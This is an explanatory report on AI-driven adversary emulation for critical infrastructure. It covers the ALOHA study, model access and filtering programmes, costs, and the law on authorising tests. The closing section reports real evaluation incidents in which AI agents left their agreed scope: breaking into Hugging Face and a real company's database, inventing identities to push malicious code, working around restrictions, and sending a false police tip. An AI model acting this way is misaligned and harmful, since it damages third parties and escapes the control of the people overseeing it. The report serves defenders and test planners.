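With ALOHA, an analyst describes the attack in plain English. According to Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026), Claude expands the description into a detailed sequence of actions, and Caldera carries them out against a test network. ALOHA then checks whether each action had the intended effect and adjusts the next one if it didn't. The analyst can change the defences and run the attack again. Anthropic notes that the scaffold also gives Claude some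 tools that the researchers coded in advance. So the study combined a language model with a scripting tool, and the published accounts don't separate what each contributed.

The researchers' estimate of three hours instead of several weeks is based on the attack on the model plant, which had more than 100 steps.

It isn't quite clear what those three hours cover. In Anthropic's account, they are the time taken to rebuild the attack. PNNL's release gives them as the time taken to defend against it, which sounds like a bigger job, but then compares them with the weeks that rebuilding usually takes. SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* gives them as the time ALOHA took to complete the attack sequences.

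The study also lacked a measured human comparison. The published accounts don't mention anyone timing a team of specialists on the same description, and they don't give the number of runs or a success rate. The closest comparison is a recollection by Kristopher Willis, a PNNL researcher, who told SIGNAL Media that a person once needed 20 to 30 days to work through a criminal group's leaked playbook and that ALOHA does it in about an hour. That attack was different from the one in the study, and the person worked on it some years ago with the tools of the time.

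Still, the time saving is probably real. Even if a skilled team could have done the whole job in 24 working hours, ALOHA would have been eight times faster. Most of the saving must come from the work between actions, such as finding a suitable tool and working out why it failed, which language models are good at. Truong attributes the saving to the speed of each small action, which might take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes. That can't be the main reason, because 100 actions at five minutes each would take a person about eight hours, not weeks, and ALOHA itself averaged nearly two minutes per step.

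The study doesn't show that an AI agent can find its own way into a waterworks, because the researchers told it which attack to rebuild. It is also unclear whether the attack disturbed the treatment process or whether anyone was defending the plant.

During one run, a ready-made tool failed and Claude reached the same objective by another method. Truong told SIGNAL Media that it had "done something outside of what we originally planned". A fixed script would have stopped or carried on without that step. Whether this adaptability is useful depends on the purpose. If the exercise is meant to show how one particular group behaves, the blue team has practised against a method that group may never use. And if the agent takes a new route after the owner changes a defence, the owner can't measure the effect of the change by comparing the two runs. The owner can avoid this by saving the sequence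 that worked and replaying it unchanged as a script.

### How much a person approves

Alford and colleagues distinguish staff "in the loop", who must make a decision before the attack continues, from staff "on the loop", who watch and step in when necessary.

If every action needed approval and each approval took two minutes, an attack of 100 steps would need more than three hours of approvals, about as long as ALOHA's whole run. That delay would be reasonable on a testbed with equipment that somebody has to repair. But it would slow the attacker too much for an exercise meant to test whether the blue team can cope with an attacker that works at machine speed.

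A compromise is to review only the risky actions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends a mode in which an automatic reviewer checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run, with more human oversight for higher-risk work. Under any arrangement, the final report should state how often a person rejected or changed an action, so that readers can tell how much of the attack was the agent's.

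### Which model, and with which filters

The choice of model can determine the result. On the 32-step corporate network, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 reached steps 17 and 11. If a weak model fails, the owner can't conclude that the network would withstand a stronger one.

But those averages don't describe what an ordinary customer gets, because CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their safeguards disabled. Providers normally restrict hacking by training the model to refuse and by screening requests with separate filters. These restrictions are sometimes hard to notice. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, automatically passes cybersecurity requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. A utility that believed it had tested itself against Fable 5 might have faced Opus 4.8 instead.

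Many defenders have run into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI tested its own models on advanced requests of the kind a red team makes, its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%. Removing the separate filters for approved customers raised this only to 2.0%, because the model's own training still made it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security specialists, responded to 95.0%. The test measured willingness and not whether the answers worked, but an owner should clearly ask for more than the removal of filters. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a successor, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

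Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of relaxed filtering. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration tests and adversary emulation. Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government and sets no target for how long that takes, so an organiser with a fixed exercise date needs to apply early.

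Two of the conditions could surprise an infrastructure owner. First, Anthropic forbids physical-world damage at every level, so anyone testing whether an attack would wreck a pump on a testbed should ask beforehand whether a sacrificial pump counts. Second, running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the top level. To get Red Team Access, an in-house team must name its lead and show evidence of its competence, such as professional certificates or a past test report.

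These access rules work against the hope that ALOHA could let "a single IT person" do adversary emulation, as Willis told IT Brew. IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026) also reports Truong's worry that models may one day refuse even approved tests. A small water utility with one IT person would probably not get Red Team Access. It could hire a testing firm, but the firm would need its own approval and a separate one for client work. The rules are understandable, since the same access would help a criminal, but they exclude some of the operators with the most to gain. Relaxed filters also carry a risk for the owner. The models involved in the incidents that led Anthropic to halt its cyber evaluations in July 2026 were running without the usual filters.

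The alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, as the organisers of Crossed Swords 2025 did. The plant's network diagrams then stay on site, whereas Anthropic's programme requires most participants to let it retain their data. No provider can change or withdraw the downloaded model, so the owner can test against the same attacker next year. However, open models are less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best ones four to seven months behind the best closed models.

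### What ten attempts cost

AISI also published what it costs to run an attempt on one of its ranges when the model may use up to 100 million tokens. Ten attempts, the number that AISI and CAISI gave each model, would cost:

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | about $850 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | about $460 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | about $12 |

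These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so an owner's bill could differ.

For the price of ten Opus attempts, an owner could buy about 700 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the cheaper model has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, at least one of the 700 will almost certainly succeed, but if it lacks a skill that the attack requires, all of them will fail. AISI's results are not enough to tell which is true, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older.

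Stronger models cost more. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the list price of Opus 4.6. If the agent used tokens in the same proportions, one attempt would cost about $425 and ten about $4,250.

The owner must also decide whether to buy more attempts or longer ones. Five attempts of 200 million tokens cost about as much as ten of 100 million. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million limit and expected it to get further with a larger token budget. Longer attempts are better for finding out how far an intruder could get, while more attempts are better for estimating how often one would succeed.

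Professional adversary simulations can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so even the $4,250 is modest. An owner who has already paid for a range has little reason to stop at one attempt.

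## Getting legal authority for the exercise

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, so an exercise needs permission from someone with the right to allow the intrusion. The model provider's approval does not replace that permission. Whoever commissions the exercise has to get it before the attack starts, usually from several people. An agent does not follow a list of actions that can be approved beforehand, so the permission has to describe which systems it may enter and what it may change.

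### Permission under American, British and European law

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Its broadest provision makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The law applies to any computer that affects interstate commerce, which in practice means almost any computer with an internet connection.

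Congress did not define "authorization" or list who can give it. Courts generally look to whoever owns or runs the machine. Congress did define "exceeding authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information one isn't entitled to. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took this to mean entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, such as particular files or databases. An agent may come across a working password for a server outside the scope of the exercise, but the password does not give anyone permission to use that server.

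The CFAA treats damage separately from access and defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Changing the set point on a pump controller would probably count. Someone who intentionally causes such damage by sending a command faces up to ten years in prison if it threatens public health or safety. The maximum is five years for someone who intentionally breaks in and recklessly causes the same harm, and generally one year for an intruder who causes damage without recklessness. An owner who lets an agent log in to a controller hasn't authorized it to stop the pump, so the permission should cover access and changes separately.

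Britain's equivalent is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Its basic offence is making a computer do something in order to access programs or data, while knowing that the access is unauthorised.

The UK Parliament defined "unauthorised" in terms of consent. Consent to access must come from someone entitled to control access "of the kind in question". Consent to other acts, such as changing a setting, must come from someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may happen. These can be different people. A water company's head of IT may be able to let testers read the email system but have no authority over the pumps, so a careful tester would also want a signature from someone responsible for the plant.

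Under the Act's provisions on impairing computers, causing an act counts as doing it, so a tester who launches an agent gains little by arguing that the software did the damage. The tester would have to argue about what they knew and intended. Supplying a program is also an offence if the supplier believes that somebody is likely to use it for one of these crimes, which a red team should remember before it gives its agent's scaffold to anyone else. The Act can also apply to testers outside Britain if the target computer is in Britain.

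*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets minimum rules that member states write into their own criminal law. It requires them to punish intentional access to a system "without right" where the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if the owner or another right holder of all or part of the system has not authorised it, or if national law does not permit it. Article 4 applies the same "without right" condition to seriously hindering or interrupting a system.

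The directive's preamble is the most favourable of these texts to testers. Recital 17 excludes people who act without criminal intent, such as someone a company has assigned to test its security. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but don't replace its articles, so a tester in Germany or Spain still needs to check the national statute. The directive's rule on tools is also narrower than the British Act's, because it requires a direct intent to use them for an offence.

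### Whose consent counts

An operator can consent to testing only on systems it controls, and a modern water utility controls less than its managers may think. A supplier may own the server its engineers use to maintain the pumps, a cloud company owns the hardware that runs the billing system, and a neighbouring utility may share a radio link or control room.

The operator can't authorise an attack on a supplier's systems, and the British test shows why most clearly. The water company isn't entitled to control access to the supplier's server, so its consent has no effect there, however sensible the exercise. The European definition leads to the same result because it refers to part owners, and American courts would probably agree. An open connection to the supplier's equipment, or its presence in the operator's own building, doesn't settle who can authorise an attack on it.

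When a system runs in the cloud, the customer normally controls the virtual machine and can authorise testers to attack it, but the host controls the hardware and the services that customers share. Large hosts publish rules on what customers may test. A human tester can read those rules and stay within them, but an agent may not recognise that one address belongs to the customer and the next to the host.

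Even public bodies can misjudge their authority to approve a test. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its security, and sheriff's deputies arrested two of the firm's staff after they entered a county courthouse at night. The state had authorised the test, but the county owned the building, and its officials disputed the state's right to permit a break-in there. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Although that test was physical, a regional water authority that authorises a test attack on a town's pumping station could face the same dispute.

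### Tests that a government offers, funds or orders

Governments can also offer a test, help pay for it or make it compulsory. The table compares seven arrangements in the form lawmakers or authorities adopted.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who tests | Live or simulated | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA assessments (US) | The operator asks, and CISA manages the queue | CISA's team | Live | The operator and CISA |
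| DORA (EU, finance) | The supervisor selects firms, normally for a test every three years | Outside testers, or in-house testers under conditions | Live | The firm, and the supervisor in summary |
| TIBER-EU (finance) | The national authority that adopts it, with the firm | Outside intelligence and red-team providers, or in-house testers under conditions | Live | The firm, and the authority in summary |
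| Cyber Solidarity Act (EU) | The Commission picks sectors, and states volunteer | Depends on the national scheme | Either | Depends on the national scheme |
| Cybersecurity Act (Singapore) | The Commissioner of Cybersecurity, who can order owners to take part | The commissioner's organisers | Either, in practice simulated | The commissioner |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) | The Secretary of Home Affairs, by written notice | The operator, sometimes with officials watching | Either | The operator and the Secretary |
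| Critical infrastructure regulations (China) | National authorities, the sector's regulator or the operator | Anyone with their approval | Usually live | The rule on approval doesn't settle this |

CISA has legal authority to give infrastructure operators technical help when they request it. The CFAA exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but CISA isn't clearly either kind of agency. The operator's request and consent are therefore a safer legal basis for CISA's red teams, though neither CISA nor the operator can consent on behalf of the operator's suppliers.

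The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is the strictest of the seven. Supervisors select banks and other financial firms for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate each firm's most likely attackers. The tests run on live systems. TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018 and later aligned with DORA, sets out how to run the tests.

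Under DORA, a financial firm must also make sure that any supplier whose systems are in scope takes part, and the firm remains fully responsible for complying. If the test might harm a supplier's other customers, the supplier can instead agree to a pooled test, in which it hires one outside tester for several of its financial clients. Water companies would find this useful, but DORA doesn't apply to them.

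The closest EU scheme for water, energy and health is the Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in February 2025. It funds coordinated "preparedness testing" in highly critical sectors, using common scenarios. Participation is voluntary, so a Dutch water company can't cite the Act as an order to give an AI agent access to its control systems.

Singapore's cybersecurity commissioner can order the owners of critical systems to take part in exercises that test their readiness for serious incidents. Close to 500 people from 11 critical sectors and the government took part in Exercise Cyber Star in 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026). Firms that sell penetration testing in Singapore need a licence.

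Australia puts more of the work on the operator. For assets the government has declared systems of national significance, the Secretary of Home Affairs can require the operator to run an exercise, let officials observe it, and hand over an evaluation report. The Secretary can also require a vulnerability assessment, and officials can do it themselves if the operator can't. But an order to run an exercise doesn't give the operator new rights over its suppliers' computers.

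China's 2021 regulations forbid anyone to probe critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities or run penetration tests on it without permission. The national cyberspace authority, the Ministry of Public Security, the sector's regulator or the operator can approve a test. Anyone testing a basic telecommunications network must also report to the telecoms ministry beforehand. The teams in the annual Huwang exercise work under this kind of permission. The Chinese rule is broader than the American one because it expressly covers probing, which is what vulnerability scanners do.

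None of the seven, as adopted, contains a rule on AI agents as attackers. The gap matters most under DORA, because its conditions for testers concern reputation, expertise, professional standards and indemnity insurance, which people and firms can meet but an AI model can't. A qualified red team could probably use an agent as one of its tools, but an exercise run entirely by an agent, with nobody qualified in charge, would probably not count as a compliant test. Singapore's licensing leads to a similar reading, since it applies to whoever sells the service. In May 2026 the commissioner sent all owners of critical systems an open letter about the security implications of advanced AI, but it isn't a testing rule. For CISA's assessments and the Australian, Chinese and EU-funded schemes, the general rules on consent apply to an agent as they do to any other tool.

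A supervisor could still object, so a bank or utility that wants an AI-led exercise to satisfy a legal duty should get the supervisor's written agreement before paying for the test.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators investigate potential vulnerabilities proactively, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament*. Martin (2026) reported in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that enforcement isn't likely before 2028.

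### When the agent goes outside its scope

Even in a properly authorised exercise, an agent can gain access to a computer belonging to someone outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that this had happened during their own evaluations, and several American law firms wrote to clients about who would be legally responsible. A court almost certainly can't convict an AI model, so the question is which person or company to hold responsible.

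The difficulty is intent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown vulnerability to get into another organisation's systems would commit a crime. An agent may exceed its scope while pursuing its goal, and the people who launched it may not have wanted that. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treated it as an open question whether a company could be liable under the CFAA for an autonomous agent's break-in.

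On one reading, the agent is a tool, and whoever set it to work is responsible for what it does. The best support for this is an appeals court ruling about a shopping agent. In March 2026 a federal court barred the AI company Perplexity from deploying its browser agent to help Amazon customers shop (Wu, 2026). The appeals court lifted that order in August, holding that the customer, not Perplexity, was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers," according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). By the same reasoning, the testing firm that directs an agent, not the model's developer, would have accessed the target, so the developer would be better protected.

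That reasoning works less well for an agent that strays. The shoppers had told Perplexity's agent to go to Amazon, but a tester who tells an agent to attack one waterworks hasn't told it to attack the next one. The court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, at an early stage of the case. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) adds that the result may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the other company's servers. In many exercises the scaffold runs on the tester's machines and exchanges only text with the model, so the tester's machines make the contact. If the whole agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may be more exposed.

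On the opposite reading, nobody has committed a crime, because nobody intended the access. This is probably right for a careful tester whose agent breaks a sensible limit without warning. It's weaker if the tester told the agent to attack everything it could find, because a prosecutor could argue that the tester intended all the resulting access. It also fails once somebody notices, because a supervisor who sees the agent in a stranger's network and lets it carry on can't easily claim that the continued access was accidental.

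British law similarly protects a tester who honestly believed that the agent would stay within its scope, because the main offences require a person to know that the access or act is unauthorised. A tester who does know can commit the more serious offences by being reckless about the damage, even without intending it. Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage, including disruption of water, energy or health services. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or seriously risks death, illness or injury, or serious damage to national security.

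Prosecutors have seldom used this section. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two young men who hacked Transport for London received five and a half years each in July 2026, and that theirs was only the second conviction under the section. Neither conviction concerned an authorised tester, so nobody knows how a court would apply the recklessness test to someone who let an agent run overnight.

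A federal charging policy gives American testers some further protection. In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people who access a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). The policy applies where "the defendant's conduct consisted of, and the defendant intended, good-faith security research" (quoted in Alston & Bird, *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions*). A tester whose agent strayed easily meets the condition on intent, but meeting the condition on conduct depends on whether a break-in at a stranger's plant still counts as research. Testers could also still face civil liability, as Ahn and Contarino (2022) pointed out in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA*, and the department can change the policy without asking Congress.

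Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 could have the opposite effect, because it directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting the criminal misuse of AI. Forkast's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously* objects that the order assumes a human controls each agent. That assumption holds fairly well for an exercise, where a named firm has launched the agent for a named client.

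### Civil claims, contracts and the provider's terms

The owner of an outside system that the agent damages is more likely to sue than to see anyone prosecuted. Lawyers consulted for the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected negligence to be the main claim. The victim would have to show that the company that created, tested or deployed the agent failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Such harm becomes easier to foresee as incidents become more frequent, so a testing firm that launches a hacking agent in 2027 will struggle to claim that nobody could have expected it to leave the target network.

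The CFAA also allows civil suits, but the victim has to prove a violation, so the problem of intent arises here too. The victim must also show one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year, a physical injury or a threat to public health. Reasonable spending on investigation and repair counts towards the $5,000, and a security consultant's fees can reach that amount in a few days. Victims can't sue under the CFAA over negligently designed software, so a claim that the developer designed the agent negligently would need to rely on other law.

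The contract governs most questions of authority between the parties to the exercise. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that breach of contract may be the most immediate basis for a legal claim when an agent violates a platform's terms. It cites an AISI test after which the code-sharing site GitHub reportedly confirmed a breach of its terms, even though AISI reported that no agent had escaped its sandbox. An agent can therefore put its operator in breach without crossing any technical barrier the operator built.

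Breaking a website's terms is seldom a crime by itself. American prosecutors generally won't charge someone solely for exceeding contractual permission, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), and the EU directive's preamble takes the same position. The British Act has no such exception, but a prosecutor must still prove that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

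The model provider's terms can be stricter than the law. Anthropic bans physical-world damage, so an owner who let an agent wreck a pump on their own testbed could breach the provider's terms even if the test was legal, and might lose access to the model halfway through the exercise. The contract with the testing firm should settle who applies for access to the model, who pays if the provider withdraws it and whose insurance covers a third party's losses. Insurers may also want to know that an agent will issue the commands, because a policy that covers mistakes by employees may not cover mistakes by software.

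### Who has to be told

Operators of essential services usually have to report serious incidents to a regulator. An exercise can lead to a report if the agent causes a real disruption, or if defenders who don't know about the exercise mistake a simulated attack for a real one.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require reports of major incidents, but to exclude those that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner or operator. If the agent gets into the plant of a neighbour who made no such request, the neighbour may have to report the intrusion.

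In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It has no general exemption for an exercise that goes wrong. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that UK providers of essential services will have to consider more data when deciding whether to report an incident. Ministers are separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, so an organiser who depends on one model should have a substitute in mind.

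British regulators may also want to know what part AI played in an incident. In February 2026 the opposition MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports cover new kinds of failure involving autonomous systems, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). In October the government tabled its own amendment, meant to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

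A 24-hour deadline leaves little time to work out from thousands of commands what an agent did. The white team should decide before the exercise who calls the regulator and who is allowed to tell the defenders that the attack is a test.

### British plans to protect good-faith testers

British researchers have campaigned for years for a statutory defence, a protection in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 that a tester could rely on in court. In February 2026 MPs proposed two clauses that would have required the government to review the Act, one of them specifically on such a defence. They withdrew both after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May the government announced that it would update the Act through a National Security Bill. Martin reported in late November that the bill was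 expected in 2027. Until then, the 1990 Act applies as it stands.

The plans are much narrower than the campaigners wanted. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes them, based on accounts from people whom officials had briefed. The defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. It would apply only to British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold. They would have to do the testing personally, and the proposals didn't address whether an AI agent's work could count. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal.

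When an operator commissions an exercise, its consent makes the intrusion lawful, whether a person or an agent carries it out. The security company Rapid7 therefore overstates the risk to commissioned exercises when it argues, in Professional Security's *Cyber law update in King's Speech 2026* (2026), that the Act exposes British defenders to criminal risk for "agentic red-teaming". The argument is stronger for researchers who test systems without being asked, and for a commissioned agent that crosses into a system whose owner never consented. Even there, the reported defence would be little help, because an attack exercise goes well beyond scanning.

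### A water utility with a contractor's gateway

Suppose a small American water utility wants an AI agent to test whether an intruder could reach its pumps. The utility owns the pumps, their controllers and the plant network. Its maintenance contractor connects through a remote-access gateway, which the contractor runs on rented cloud servers and also uses for eleven other utilities.

The utility can authorise an attack on its own network, including the pumps, but not on the most likely route to them, a gateway that belongs to the contractor and runs on the cloud host's hardware. The maintenance contract may let the utility audit the contractor's security, but permission to read audit reports doesn't cover breaking in.

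The utility has three reasonable choices. It can get the contractor's written consent and check the cloud host's testing rules. It can leave the gateway out and start the agent where the contractor's connection enters the plant, which tests the plant's defences but not the contractor's. Or it can have the contractor build a copy of the gateway that connects to no other customer. The second choice is the cheapest and needs the fewest signatures, but the final report should make clear that nobody tested the gateway.

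Suppose the contractor consents, and during the run the agent gets from the gateway into a second utility's control screen but changes nothing. The second utility spends $12,000 investigating. That is above the CFAA's $5,000 minimum, but the utility would still have to prove that somebody intentionally accessed its system without authorisation. If the testing firm had set clear limits and stopped the agent promptly, this would be hard to prove, and a negligence claim would be more promising. That claim would depend on whether the firm knew that the gateway served other utilities and what it did about it.

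The case changes if the contractor never consented. The firm would then have intentionally attacked the contractor's gateway without permission from anyone entitled to give it, and its good intentions towards the utility would not be authorisation. The case also changes if the firm's supervisor saw the second utility's screen at 2:10 a.m. and let the agent continue until 3:00, because someone at the firm would then have known for 50 minutes that the agent had reached the second utility.

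If the plant had been in England, those 50 minutes would matter more than the $12,000, because the main offences depend on knowledge, not on the size of the loss. If the agent had also stopped the second utility's pumps during that time, prosecutors could consider section 3ZA.

The contractor can prevent most of this by disconnecting the other eleven utilities from the gateway while the agent runs. If those utilities can't go without remote maintenance for that long, they should at least know the test date and have a number to call.

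## Keeping the agent within the agreed limits

The contractor's gateway is an invented example, but agents have strayed into strangers' systems during real tests. In the best-documented case, AISI discovered in July 2026 that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations over three days.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all, and each agent had to solve a security challenge by itself. Staff gave the agents open internet access so they could fetch tools, as a capable human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do without them. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

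In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to a public open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. The agent invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but it considered several cases close calls because alert people had prevented the damage and no technical barrier would have.

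Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so they aren't 19 independent failures. The share of runs with a violation is more useful for planning an exercise. Mythos 5 went outside the agreed limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If each run independently had that risk, ten runs would include at least one violation about 90% of the time (1 − 0.79^10). The figure won't apply exactly to another exercise, because some agents built on what others had left behind and some task prompts were faulty. But it shows how a problem that most runs avoid can become likely during an exercise.

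The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within minutes, the team started to review the agent's activity, then found the proposed code change and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The main weakness was the three-day delay in detection, which AISI attributes partly to having no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

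The other causes lie in how staff set up the test. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them what they must not do with it. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't cover the internet. The task was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it had no solution within the rules. That can't be the full explanation, because agents also strayed in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI's technical report also lists the disabled filters as a possible factor, according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service.

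AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The first caveat offers infrastructure owners limited reassurance, because a serious red-team exercise reproduces many of those conditions: the agent has orders to attack, a hard target and relaxed filters.

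### OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's agents caused more damage earlier the same month. According to its technical report, OpenAI was testing whether models could find weaknesses in software and build working attacks on them. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep agents off the open internet, but from 8 July they reached it and looked for the answers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

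Hugging Face noticed the attack first and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and on 20 July staff found evidence that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later reported on the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices.

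OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, a security company. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. In one test, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January.

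The cases that Anthropic published in October are milder. They come from tests and internal use on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions to reach data, among other things. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the best-known case. On 18 July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, and they found that the site had marked the tip as spam.

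| Incident | The agent's task | Limit that failed | Who noticed | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Solve a cyber range | A scope that didn't cover the internet | AISI's security team | Three days | Staff must justify internet access, and AISI is adding live monitoring |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Build attacks in a closed environment | Isolation from the internet | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days until OpenAI made the link | Tighter network limits and wider monitoring |
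| Anthropic and Irregular | Find hidden data on an invented network | Isolation that staff wrongly believed was in place | Anthropic, from old records | Up to about seven months | No internet by default, checks before each test, live monitoring |
| Anthropic, real websites | Various, including example tasks on web pages | Restrictions at which Claude should have stopped | Anthropic | 81 days until the Philadelphia police knew | No live web access in internal evaluations |

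Only OpenAI's agents had to get past the barrier around their test to reach the internet. AISI had chosen to allow access, and Anthropic didn't know that its partner's machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's mistake is probably the easiest for an infrastructure owner to repeat, because often one company builds the range, another brings the agent, and each assumes that the other has checked the connections.

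No one watching the runs stopped the agents in any of the three hacking cases. AISI noticed a side effect, the victim in OpenAI's case raised the alarm, and Anthropic found its case by searching its archive.

### Writing the scope as instructions

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced filters to commit to a set of practices published in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These practices don't apply to customers using an ordinary filtered model. Anthropic is preparing similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5, which runs without the filters.

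One practice is to state the scope in every prompt, including the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants these written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A description can be wrong, as it was in the prompts for the Irregular tests, and an agent that believes it is cut off from the outside world can treat any system it reaches as part of the exercise. An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

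Evidence that such wording works is mixed. In a follow-up study, Anthropic reran parts of its incidents with altered details. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Evidence that the target might be real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Two newer models did better but still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of simulated reruns. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. This setup changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a written scope.

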